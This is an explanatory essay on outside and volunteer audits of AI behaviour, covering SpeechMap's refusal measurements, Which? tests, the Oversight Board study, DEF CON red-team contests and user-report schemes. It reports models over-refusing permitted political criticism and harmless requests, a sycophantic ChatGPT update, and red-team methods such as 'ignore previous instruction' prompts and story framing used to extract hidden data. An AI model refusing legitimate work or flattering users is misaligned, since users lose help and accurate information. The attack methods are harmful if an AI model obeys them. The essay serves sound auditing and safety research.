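# Independent Volunteer Audits of AI Behaviour: What They Have Achieved and Where They Fail

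## What an outside audit of AI behaviour is and who does it

An outside audit of an AI system is a test of its behaviour by people whom the system's maker neither employs nor hires for the audit. The auditors check a claim or look for harm, and publish their results and method. Companies that make or sell AI systems also run their own tests, and some let chosen organisations test under contract, but outside auditors usually come uninvited. A volunteer audit is one in which unpaid people do most of the work, often with donations covering expenses.

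One recent outside audit came from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to rule on disputes over what people may post on its platforms. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor describes how a group at the Board asked ten widely used language models to write material critical of governments and political leaders. The models refused more than twice as often for five repressive governments (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) as for five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

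### What makes a test an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complain that it has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, whereas in social science an audit study is a field experiment that measures discrimination. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, offer a workable definition between these two: an audit is an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. This excludes papers on fairness in the abstract or on a toy algorithm trained for the paper.

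Other definitions of an audit are stricter. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word only for a process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) goes further and does not count outside tests without adequate access as audits in the conventional sense. These stricter definitions also exclude much professional work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, sets three conditions: an independent auditor, adherence to a standard, and a view of the whole system and its risks. Most of the audits it collected lacked an external, independent auditor, and it reports similar shortcomings on standards.

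The broad sense of "audit" is therefore the more useful one, but it has a drawback. A volunteer who catches a system misbehaving has evidence of a problem, but finding no misbehaviour does not show that the system is sound.

An audit differs from a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark need not imply anything about how a particular vendor's system should behave. Some audits also use a fixed set of questions. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks whether models will help users write contentious speech, gives every model the same requests. It is an audit because it names the vendors, holds them to an expectation and publishes a ranking in the hope of influencing them. An audit of this kind can have the same flaws as a benchmark, such as invalid questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)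 cites a review that found 42% of the questions invalid in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

A user complaint describes a single case, which is not enough to establish a problem. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) explains that YouTube might recommend one odd video to one viewer for any number of reasons, and that the recommendation becomes a problem only if it is part of a widespread pattern. Many audits still start with complaints, and reporters who investigate algorithms often begin with tips from readers.

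A vendor testing its own AI has more access to the system than an outsider does, but it also has a motive to judge the system leniently. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, accepts that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time. It still judges them unlikely to suffice, because a firm that evaluates itself may be more forgiving than an outsider and often keeps the results private.

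### What the auditor is testing

A model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. A product is what someone builds around a model, such as an app with a chat window, filters and perhaps a search tool. Most products also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the vendor places before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. People use the product through the app, but auditors tend to prefer to reach the model through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other software, because a script can send thousands of requests and save every reply.

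It matters whether an auditor has tested the model or a product built on it, because either can cause refusals. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) points out that when a model refuses political criticism, the refusal can carry over into every product that uses the model, and users may not know. A product's instructions can also cause refusals that the model would not otherwise make. After xAI changed the system prompt it was adding to Grok 4 Fast, one version of the model went from fulfilling 77.9% of SpeechMap's requests to fulfilling 97.9%. An auditor who attributed the first run's refusals to the model itself would have been measuring mostly the effect of the system prompt.

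A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, but it is harder to classify replies that evade the request, or those SpeechMap has found that refuse outright and then deliver exactly what the user wanted. Counting refusals also misses replies that do the opposite of what the user asked. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, reports that when its research partners at Princeton asked for social media posts opposing a given view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time.

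Outside auditors nearly always have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. They see that a model refused and have to guess why. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators of the leading models get no more access than an ordinary user.

### Who pays, and who opens the door

Two questions sort the auditors better than their job titles do: who pays them, and who grants them access.

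A developer who goes by the name xlr8harder created SpeechMap (dev.ua, *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*). Donations pay for running the models, and the developer has only the access that any customer can buy. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger volunteer effort at the hacker conference DEF CON, where over 2,000 people, students among them, tried to break the chatbots of several large vendors, including OpenAI and Google. The vendors had agreed to supply the models, so the volunteers depended on them for access but were otherwise independent.

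Academics rely on universities and research grants. Their best-known audit is Gender Shades, which measured how commercial face-analysis products performed on faces of different sex and skin tone. Academic audits are not always independent, however. Birhane and colleagues surveyed 341 academic audit studies and found that many prominent ones had co-authors at large technology companies, who were usually examining their own employers' systems.

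Charities and campaigning non-profits rely mainly on donations and test on behalf of the people they represent, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did with Amazon's face recognition. Consumer testing organisations, such as Consumer Reports, serve buyers and get much of their income from them. Journalists work for outlets that sell news or, like ProPublica, rely on grants and donations. None of these groups needs the vendor's consent to start an audit, but all of them need the vendor to keep selling them access.

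Unlike volunteers, contracted evaluators need the vendor's consent. One such evaluator is METR, a non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Contracted evaluators can see internal documents that volunteers cannot, but Brundage and colleagues observe that they work under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely learns, and that the vendor can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They depend on the vendor's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) also identifies non-disclosure agreements and competition for the next contract as pressures on them.

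The usual labels, "internal" and "external", do little to distinguish the groups because researchers define them differently. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts recognised audit firms as external. Prize schemes are hard to classify under either definition. When Twitter offered a bounty in 2021 for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm, outsiders did the testing, but Twitter chose what they tested.

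### From housing tests to algorithms

Outside audits began as a way to study race discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document how Black residents fared. They had no civil rights statute to invoke, so they could only persuade. By the 1960s, fair housing groups were using paired testing, which the US housing department (HUD) explains in *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). Two testers with equivalent incomes and circumstances, one Black and one white, approach the same landlord or agent, and each records what happens. If the agent offers the white tester more flats, race is the most likely reason. HUD first used the method nationally in 1977, when 300 Black and 300 white testers answered newspaper advertisements in 40 metropolitan areas (*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*, 1979). By HUD's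 account, campaigners used the method before the government did, although Sandvig and colleagues credit government economists with inventing it.

Paired testing also distinguishes between gross and net measures of discrimination, which AI auditors still need to do. Suppose agents favour the white tester in 30 tests out of 100 and the Black tester in 18. The gross measure is 30%, and the net measure is the difference between the two figures, 12%. In its 2012 study of 8,047 paired tests, HUD put more weight on the net measure because agents often treat people differently for accidental reasons, though it conceded that the net measure can understate total discrimination. Language models are similarly inconsistent and can refuse a request, then grant the same request a minute later, so a raw count of unequal answers will overstate the bias.

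Instead of sending testers, social scientists later mailed employers matched résumés under different names. Later audits examined decisions made by programs rather than people. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Penn HCI places this result at the start of AI auditing in its teaching slides. A year later Sandvig and colleagues set out five general designs for auditing algorithms from outside. An auditor can obtain and read the code, collect what ordinary users see, send automated queries, have programs pose as users, or recruit people to act as testers.

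They doubted that reading code would achieve much, since an algorithm of normal complexity shows its behaviour only when it runs on real data. They preferred a "collaborative audit", in which recruited volunteers would act as secret shoppers. They also saw that the politics would differ from those of a housing study, which estimated how common discrimination was among thousands of landlords, none of whom mattered individually. An algorithm audit targets one named company, which makes it more like investigative reporting and likely to meet organised opposition.

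SpeechMap most closely resembles the automated-query audits, a design that Sandvig and colleagues thought weak at identifying causes because the auditor only observes and varies nothing. Language models reduce this problem because the auditor writes the whole request and can change one word while keeping the rest. The Oversight Board's test varies the country in this way, but countries differ in more than their tolerance of criticism. The models may have been trained on less text about Cambodia than about Chile, or on text in different languages. The test found that refusal rates differ between countries. Suzor's further conclusion, that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive states, is plausible but needs more evidence than that difference.

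### Two older trades to measure against

Consumer testing is older than AI auditing. Consumers' Research, an American laboratory, began work in 1929, according to EBSCO. Duke University Libraries' *Consumer Reports Archives Exhibitions* describes how the laboratory fired several employees who had tried to organise a union in 1935, how colleagues walked out in sympathy, and how a group meeting in New York founded Consumers Union, now Consumer Reports, the following February. Which? started in a converted London garage in 1957 and now tests over 3,000 products a year, according to Consumers International's *Which?*. Both Consumer Reports and Which? test goods and publish the results for buyers. Consumer Reports accepts no outside advertising or free samples and sends mystery shoppers to buy what it tests, according to JCPL's library guide *Consumer Reports*.

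Consumer product testing is a fair comparison because the tester, like the outside AI auditor, has no contract or special access and relies mainly on publication to have an effect. The comparison's main weakness is that a vendor can alter a model overnight, while a toaster does not change after someone buys it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may mislead within days or weeks. The tester can also examine a toaster out of its maker's sight, whereas requests to a commercial model normally pass through the vendor's computers. People also broadly agree on what makes good toast, but not on what makes good political satire.

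Accountability journalism, which tests or investigates algorithms to show whom they harm, is much younger. In an early related project that did not investigate harm, a journalist at *The Atlantic* queried Netflix repeatedly in 2014 and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, set the pattern for serious work. The Markup, a newer outlet, recruited a panel of people whose browsers recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Reporters combine such measurements with interviews and documents.

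Journalists also audit AI systems from the outside. Birhane and colleagues rate journalists' audits the most consequential of the kinds they examined, though they looked closely at only two outlets, both chosen for their prominence. These audits are a demanding standard for volunteers, who lack resources such as sources inside institutions and an established audience. Journalists' subjects are also different. A defendant given a wrong risk score can go on the record, but there is seldom a comparable victim when a model refuses to write a satirical poem.

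### What counts as success

There are four tests of how well an audit has done, and an audit can pass some and fail others. For example, it can produce an accurate finding that every company ignores.

The finding has to be true of the system under the conditions the auditor states. When the ACLU ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, the product wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that it recommended a confidence threshold of 99% for public safety work. The ACLU had used the default of 80%, and Vecchione and colleagues side with the ACLU, arguing that audits should test actual use. The result holds for the product at its default threshold but does not show how it performs at the recommended one.

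Other people must be able to reproduce an audit's result, allowing for chance. To do this, they need the questions, the settings, the system's replies and the scoring rule, and the same version of the system must still be available.

An audit can be credited with an effect only if the product or the vendor's policy changed and evidence ties that change to the audit. It is not enough that the change came after the audit. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments and later announced that it would stop analysing candidates' faces. But Birhane and colleagues note that the announcement came only after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, and the complaint explains the change at least as well as the audit does.

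Finally, the change has to last. A vendor can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and restore the old one just as quickly, and the old behaviour can return by accident in a new model. A retest on the day of the repair cannot detect a later reversal, so somebody has to put the same questions to later versions.

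## How an audit is run, from questions to score

By spring 2026 SpeechMap had collected 569,000 responses from 269 models, or about 2,100 per model. Its developer has published the data and explained many of the choices behind it, which makes the project a good example to follow from first question to final score. By contrast, when the consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025, it asked only 40 questions and had its own experts mark the answers. The overall scores, published in November, ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity.

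### Choosing the behaviour

An auditor has to decide what a system should do before testing whether it does it. SpeechMap's standard is that models should help with contentious writing, and a reader who thinks they should decline some of its requests will see the ranking differently. The developer says the aim is to follow trends, not to reach 100% compliance, so that users can make informed choices and any company that becomes more restrictive at least does so on purpose. Even so, a leaderboard with the highest percentage at the top presents more compliance as better.

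The Oversight Board chose a narrower behaviour, criticism of governments and leaders, which international human rights law protects. That gives its expectation firmer support, but the law restrains governments, so applying it to a company's chatbot requires a further argument.

Auditors can also test a model against its vendor's own documentation. In 2024 the DEF CON conference ran a contest to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour outside the intent and scope described in the model's documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), an account by people who ran the contest, points out that nobody can show a violation of an intent that the vendor never stated. To make sure there were claims the model could violate, the organisers deliberately wrote unachievable ones into the documentation. Commercial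 vendors are unlikely to do the same, and this approach favours vendors that make few or vague claims, because auditors have less to test them against.

### Writing the questions

The choice of questions can affect a refusal rate more than the choice of model does. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same group of recent models several public sets of harmless requests. On XSTest, an older set of requests that merely sound dangerous, the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests. On FalseReject, a newer and trickier set, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. Two auditors could each use one of these sets honestly and get opposite impressions of whether today's models refuse too much.

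Question sets also become less useful over time. Models from xAI and Mistral have scored above 98% on SpeechMap, which leaves almost no room to record an improvement. The developer has found topics that the set doesn't cover well and is considering adding some. But new questions would make new scores hard to compare with old ones, and the project's purpose is to compare results over time.

Small details of wording can change what a question tests. Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the allowance for this British tax-free savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. The wrong figure turned a test of investing knowledge into a test of whether the tools would correct a customer. In a later test, Which? asked about travel insurance without mentioning the United Kingdom, and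 several tools gave answers suited to Americans. A British customer could easily leave the country out, so the omission made the test more realistic.

Wording can also introduce the bias that the auditor is looking for. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write everyday scenarios, then checked whether AI characters of different races, genders and politics chose differently. They threw out a scenario about race that offered a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products", because the wording could link race with foreignness. To catch subtler cases, two researchers read each scenario without knowing which trait it was meant to test. They looked again at 40 scenarios where the trait seemed guessable and excluded 26. A volunteer could do the same check for free with a friend's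 help.

### App or API

An audit on SpeechMap's scale would hardly be possible without an API. Which? instead used the tools much as a customer would. This is slow, but it measures what the public receives. The researchers used a clean browser with a British internet address, running inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that they reset to the same starting point between runs so that one question could not affect the next.

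The answers people get still depend on the settings. OpenAI responded to the 2025 test by recommending ChatGPT's built-in search tool. After the later test, it told Which? that its own trials with search on had produced different results. As with the ACLU test that Amazon objected to, the result still holds for the settings used, as long as the auditor states them.

An API does not necessarily give access to the bare model either. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a filter in front of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 790. Of the prompts the filter stopped, 517 came from sets whose makers had labelled them harmless. Counting only the model's written refusals would have missed about half of the refusals a customer encounters, and attributing all of them to the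 model would have misidentified the cause. GPT-5 mini had no such blocks in the same test, so a table of the two models' results compares Claude and its filter with GPT-5 mini alone.

### Collecting the answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one reply is weak evidence of how it usually answers that question. These differences tend to cancel out over thousands of questions but not over a handful, and an auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about one particular request needs to send it repeatedly.

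Auditors also need a rule for questions that get no answer. TrackingAI, which gives chatbots a political quiz, asks a refused question ten times, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the chatbot still refuses, the project scores the last answer the chatbot did give and notes the refusal. This is reasonable for estimating a chatbot's politics, but it would defeat the purpose of SpeechMap, which studies the refusals themselves.

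When Which? tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, a summary appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? scaled the score to compensate and considers it comparable with the others, but the comparison holds only if the overviews would have done about as well on the other 12 questions. The overviews scored 70%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini chatbot. If they had averaged 65% on those 12 questions, they would have scored below Gemini.

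### How much forty questions can show

Suppose a chatbot passes 64% of the questions in an auditor's pass/fail test. If the questions are a random sample of all those the auditor might have asked, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of questions. With 40 questions, the margin is about 15 percentage points, so the chatbot's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. With 1,000 questions, it is about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks with the square root of their number.

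ChatGPT scored 64% in the Which? test, but the 15-point margin does not apply directly to that score. The experts gave partial credit, which makes scores vary less than pass/fail marking with the same average. The six tools also answered the same questions, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable. The 16-point gap between Perplexity and Meta AI may well reflect a real difference, but the order of the four tools between 68% and 71% means very little.

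In 2026 Which? put 15 questions about money to five tools, and Perplexity, the winner in 2025, came joint last with 60%. Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, because a pass/fail test of 15 questions with a 64% pass rate would have a margin of error of around 24 points. The tools, subjects and marking criteria had also changed since 2025, so Perplexity's fall is weak evidence that it got worse. But the individual errors Which? found were errors regardless of the sample size. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist and sent people to a pensions service that had closed.

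A larger audit set reduces only random error. SpeechMap has enough requests to make its margin of error small, but its developer chose them because they are contentious, instead of sampling what people ask chatbots to write. A 30% refusal rate on SpeechMap therefore does not mean that chatbots refuse 30% of ordinary users' requests.

### Grading the answers

SpeechMap puts nearly every reply into one of three categories. A "complete" reply does what the user asked, a "denial" refuses, and an "evasive" reply does neither properly. Across the whole collection, 63.6% of replies were complete, 28.3% were denials and 7.4% were evasive.

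The easiest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared this method with a judge that assessed the actual outcome. The phrase search overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate (32.8%, against 20.9% from the judge) because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. It understated Claude Opus 5's rate (7.0%, against 11.5%) because that model words its refusals conversationally. As a result, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5, when the judged difference was less than twofold.

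SpeechMap uses a language model as a judge to read each reply and assign it a category. Such judges are good enough to detect when a model refuses and then complies, but they disagree with one another. On a test batch weighted towards the harder categories, most candidate judges agreed with the existing one on slightly under 80% of replies. When the project changed judges in spring 2026, about 5% of all gradings changed, nearly all of them into or out of "evasive". Claims about complete replies are therefore safer than claims about evasive ones. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports that the developer has also conceded that the judges may have biases.

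The experts at Which?, some of whom work on its money and legal helplines, could catch mistakes that take professional knowledge to spot. When Gemini advised a customer to withhold money from a builder after a bad job, they recognised that this could put the customer in breach of contract. Experts are expensive, though, and the test covered only 228 answers.

Besides accuracy, they marked answers on relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which largely meant whether an answer carried suitable warnings. In the 2026 test, accuracy was worth 20 marks out of 100, so an inaccurate answer could still do well if it was clear and told the reader to consult a professional. This may be a sensible way to rate advice, but an overall score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the answers were right.

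### From grades to a ranking

SpeechMap ranks companies as well as models. Each company's index is a six-month exponential moving average of the scores of all the models it released, grouped by month. The new index is a weighted mix of the latest month's score and the previous index, so old results fade gradually instead of dropping out. The usual convention for six periods gives the latest month a weight of two sevenths. At that weight, an index of 95 would fall to about 91 if the company's new models averaged 80.

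This smooths out one odd release, but it can hide differences that matter to users. In spring 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning on (when the model works through a problem before answering) and 62.6% with it off. SpeechMap reported that the second figure lowered xAI's average enough for Mistral to take first place. Someone who used Grok only with reasoning on would have found it about as permissive as any model on the list.

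A company's rank can depend more on what the auditor includes than on how the auditor averages it. When SpeechMap introduced its index, xAI ranked first, Mistral second, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth out of 19 companies. The Future of Free Speech also ranked xAI first, but put OpenAI second, Anthropic third and Mistral sixth out of eight. It tested one model from each company with more than 500 prompts and also reviewed the companies' service terms and transparency reports. It too found Mistral among the most willing to produce controversial content, so the difference in Mistral's rank apparently comes from how much weight each audit gave to company documents.

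### Publishing the data

All of SpeechMap's code, requests, replies and gradings are public, and an outside group has already regraded the replies with other models. Which? published its scores, a summary of its method and a selection of answers. Google complained that it had not been able to see the searches or responses, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's different results came from the search setting, a newer model or chance. A chatbot may never give the same answer again, so the saved reply is often the only evidence. Consumer testers can publish less detail about a product such as a toaster, because a sceptical manufacturer can repeat the test on another one.

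Complete records also guard against misreporting by testers. At the 2024 DEF CON contest, the software logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not report the failures and leave out the successes. When McGregor and colleagues checked samples of the logs, they found several submissions whose arguments did not match the data.

### What a crowd can find

SpeechMap and Which? can find only the problems their questions cover. A crowd may find others, because each person brings different knowledge and tries different things, but it is hard to turn what the crowd finds into a measurement.

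At DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes to make language models misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers of the eight models as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. It also quotes an organiser saying that these companies, the White House and civil society groups were equal partners in designing the challenges. The 21 challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a landmark or make an arithmetic mistake.

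The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them as successes, and graders accepted 2,702. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules*, which summarises the published results, gives this as 15.5% of all conversations. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instruction failed all 580 times, while requests to write a poem, tell a story or follow a script were among the most successful.

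Many successful attacks looked like ordinary use. According to the final report's key findings, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), innocent users may steer a model towards what they want to hear. In one example, a model accepted the false premise that Qatar has large reserves of iron ore. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, said in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* that companies and critics should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

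The conversations are good evidence that this happens. The 15.5% figure is much harder to use, since it depends on how difficult the challenges were and how skilled the participants were. It doesn't help compare vendors either, because the dataset did not label replies by vendor, and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Conversations were also spread unevenly across challenges, with 2,350 for the credit card challenge and 191 for the one on whether models treat majority and minority groups inconsistently.

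### Why one failure was not enough

The organisers of the 2024 contest required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2023, one striking conversation had been enough as evidence.

Suppose a vendor says its filter misses one harmful request in a hundred. If 495 people each try 20 harmful requests, they will collect about 99 failures. All of these would be genuine, but they would only confirm what the vendor had already admitted. To show a new flaw, the volunteers would have to find a kind of request that gets through much more often than the vendor says.

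In 2024, 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who began by submitting single prompts that had got past OLMo's safeguards and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The judges then offered $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants could mass-produce single failures, so at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for prompts that merely disguised a harmful request. The engineer went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all.

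The stricter rule produced better evidence but required a lot of human work. Judges read every report and often had to decide whether something counted as harm when the answer depended on the user's intentions or local law. Allen Institute staff sat on the panel, so the vendor was helping to judge complaints about its own model. During the contest, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the model an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Many reports therefore reflected how the filter was connected as much as how the model behaved.

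### Guided crowds and paid crowds

Later researchers have tried to give crowds more structure. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website, described in *WeAudit*, that helps ordinary users test an image generator and report what they find. It shows the results of two prompts side by side and offers examples from earlier audits. Users who file a report describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom. In the trial, 45 students at an American university each spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, and for the next three weeks they could discuss the findings on the website's forum. They wrote 164 reports.

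Comparing results seems to have helped the students find problems. About 74% of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. But the trial had no control group without the feature, so we can't tell how many of these problems the students would have found anyway.

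The examples had a more mixed effect. Students who looked at more examples filed reports at a higher rate, but often submitted close variations on what they had just read. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, even though the website pointed out neglected topics. When students have all seen the same examples, their reports are less varied than you would expect from the size of the group.

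Deng and colleagues then paid 84 other people to check whether the reports made sense. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found a result harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of minorities who were underrepresented among the checkers. If so, a majority vote would have discarded the reports that a crowd is best placed to contribute. Ten people who evaluate AI in industry said they found the reports useful, which is encouraging but does not show that any company fixed a problem.

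Alexander and colleagues used a crowd differently, to decide which problems deserve attention. They based scenarios on everyday activities from an American survey of how people spend their time, and had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each social group in each scenario. They measured bias as the gap between the group that chose an action most often and the group that chose it least. If 90% of the conservative characters and 40% of the liberal ones kept a paper diary, with the other groups in between, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

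This search produced 506 cases of apparent bias. It cannot show how common bias is, because the researchers were looking for it and rewrote scenarios up to three times when no difference appeared. They also did not adjust their 5% significance threshold for the repeated attempts. About 40 of the 804 combinations of activity and social trait they tested would pass that threshold by chance on a single attempt, and rewriting would add more. Two other models put the groups in the same order in over 92% of the 306 cases rerun, so the results are probably not just chance findings from GPT-5.4. But the reruns used the same characters, and new ones might have produced different results.

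The researchers then showed those 306 cases, two at a time, to 500 American adults, who were paid $3 each and made 8,010 choices about which case needed review more. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Across all the choices, however, the crowd gave clearly higher or lower priority to 70 cases, when random choices would have produced about 17.

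Some participants overlooked bias because it matched what they already believed. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that the AI made women look scared of anyone who rang the bell, while another thought the behaviour was fitting. Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority overall, including one in which every non-binary character made the same choice. Such rankings reflect what a particular group finds objectionable, which can differ a good deal from what does harm.

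### Collecting reports from users

Somebody had organised all of these crowds to test systems. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose instead collecting reports from people who run into problems during normal use. In their scheme, people affected by one system report what happened to them, an administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain patterns in the reports trigger action. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they rarely show how any one system behaves. The researchers know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

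The method is modelled on the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One person's illness after a vaccination proves very little, so analysts look for illnesses that turn up in the reports for a given vaccine more often than they normally would. Analysis of such reports helped to show that the raised risk of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla similarly used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who did not speak English fared worst.

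Social media already does some of this work, unreliably. In April 2025 many users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people had the same problem. They contrast this with Reddit posts from about the same time about people whose long conversations with ChatGPT seemed to feed severe delusions. Those posts brought no comparable response. The researchers accept that the delusions were harder to fix than a bad update, but think that individual stories also made it easier to miss a pattern.

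A purpose-built reporting system would still receive reports only from people who noticed a problem, knew where to report it and made the effort. If one group reports twice as often as another, it may be suffering twice the harm or may be more willing to complain. An administrator can make assumptions about how much reporting rates differ, or investigate a sample of reports. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many people used the AI system without trouble, and usually only the vendor has that number.

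## Who pays for the testing

Vendors charge for every reply their models give, so SpeechMap has to pay for each answer it collects and then for the grading. It asks for donations through Ko-fi, a website for small gifts. SpeechMap calls its computing costs "substantial", but they are tiny by the standards of consumer testing.

### What a volunteer audit costs

Until spring 2026, SpeechMap spent an average of $9.91 on grading each model, and its developer put grading at "perhaps 1/3rd" of spending over time. At that price, grading all 269 models would have cost about $2,700, which implies a total of about $8,000, or $30 per model and 1.4 cents per reply. These are estimates that depend heavily on the developer's rough figure for grading's share of spending. If that share was a quarter, the total would be nearer $10,700.

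The project then switched to a cheaper judge, which cut the cost of grading by 93%, to $0.66 per model. Collecting the replies still costs about $20 per model, so the total cost fell by a little under a third. The saving is more useful for regrading, because regrading the entire collection now costs about $180, which a volunteer can afford whenever there is doubt about a judge.

The cheaper judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, is made by xAI, one of the companies that SpeechMap ranks. The old judge, GPT-4o, also came from a ranked company, OpenAI. The developer looked for a way around this. Running an open model on rented hardware would have given the project more control but made it harder to cut costs, and small custom-built judges did badly on difficult replies.

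The switch doesn't seem to have favoured xAI. It stayed in second place and made none of the ten models whose scores rose most, although several of its models were already too close to 100% to rise much. Anthropic lost the most, falling from 42.9 to 39.3 on the company index. The developer observes that many of the models that did worse after the switch had low scores under both judges. The project has kept all the old gradings, so anyone who distrusts the new judge can compare the two sets.

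The $8,000 does not include website hosting or, more importantly, unpaid work. To choose the new judge, the team put together 500 test replies, compared several models on them and reviewed 60 disputed grades by hand. Nobody has published how many hours the unpaid work took. One person working five hours a week for a year, at an assumed $50 an hour, would contribute $13,000 worth of labour, more than the estimated computing bill for the project's whole life.

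Better-funded audits can also pay for more labour than a volunteer can. The Oversight Board collected 13,524 replies for its study of political criticism. At SpeechMap's average cost, these would have come to about $190, which a volunteer could pay out of pocket. But the Oversight Board also had people label 1,090 replies to build its automated grader, had two reviewers check each of another 390, and commissioned an outside firm, Duco Advisors, to review the research.

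SpeechMap relies on small donations, so no single donor can dictate what it does. But it depends on people who share its outlook, because its developer appeals to readers who think limits on what models will write matter for freedom of speech. Some of these donors might lose interest if SpeechMap started reporting that most refusals were reasonable.

### What subscribers pay for

Testing physical products costs far more. Consumer Reports spends $33 million a year on product testing and tested over 2,300 products in 2025, according to its *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*. That is about $14,000 per product, compared with SpeechMap's $30 per model, though some of the money probably goes on surveys and updating older ratings. Its testers work in 63 laboratories. The organisation buys products that vary by region, such as house paint and food, in several parts of the country, according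 to its *Research & Testing*.

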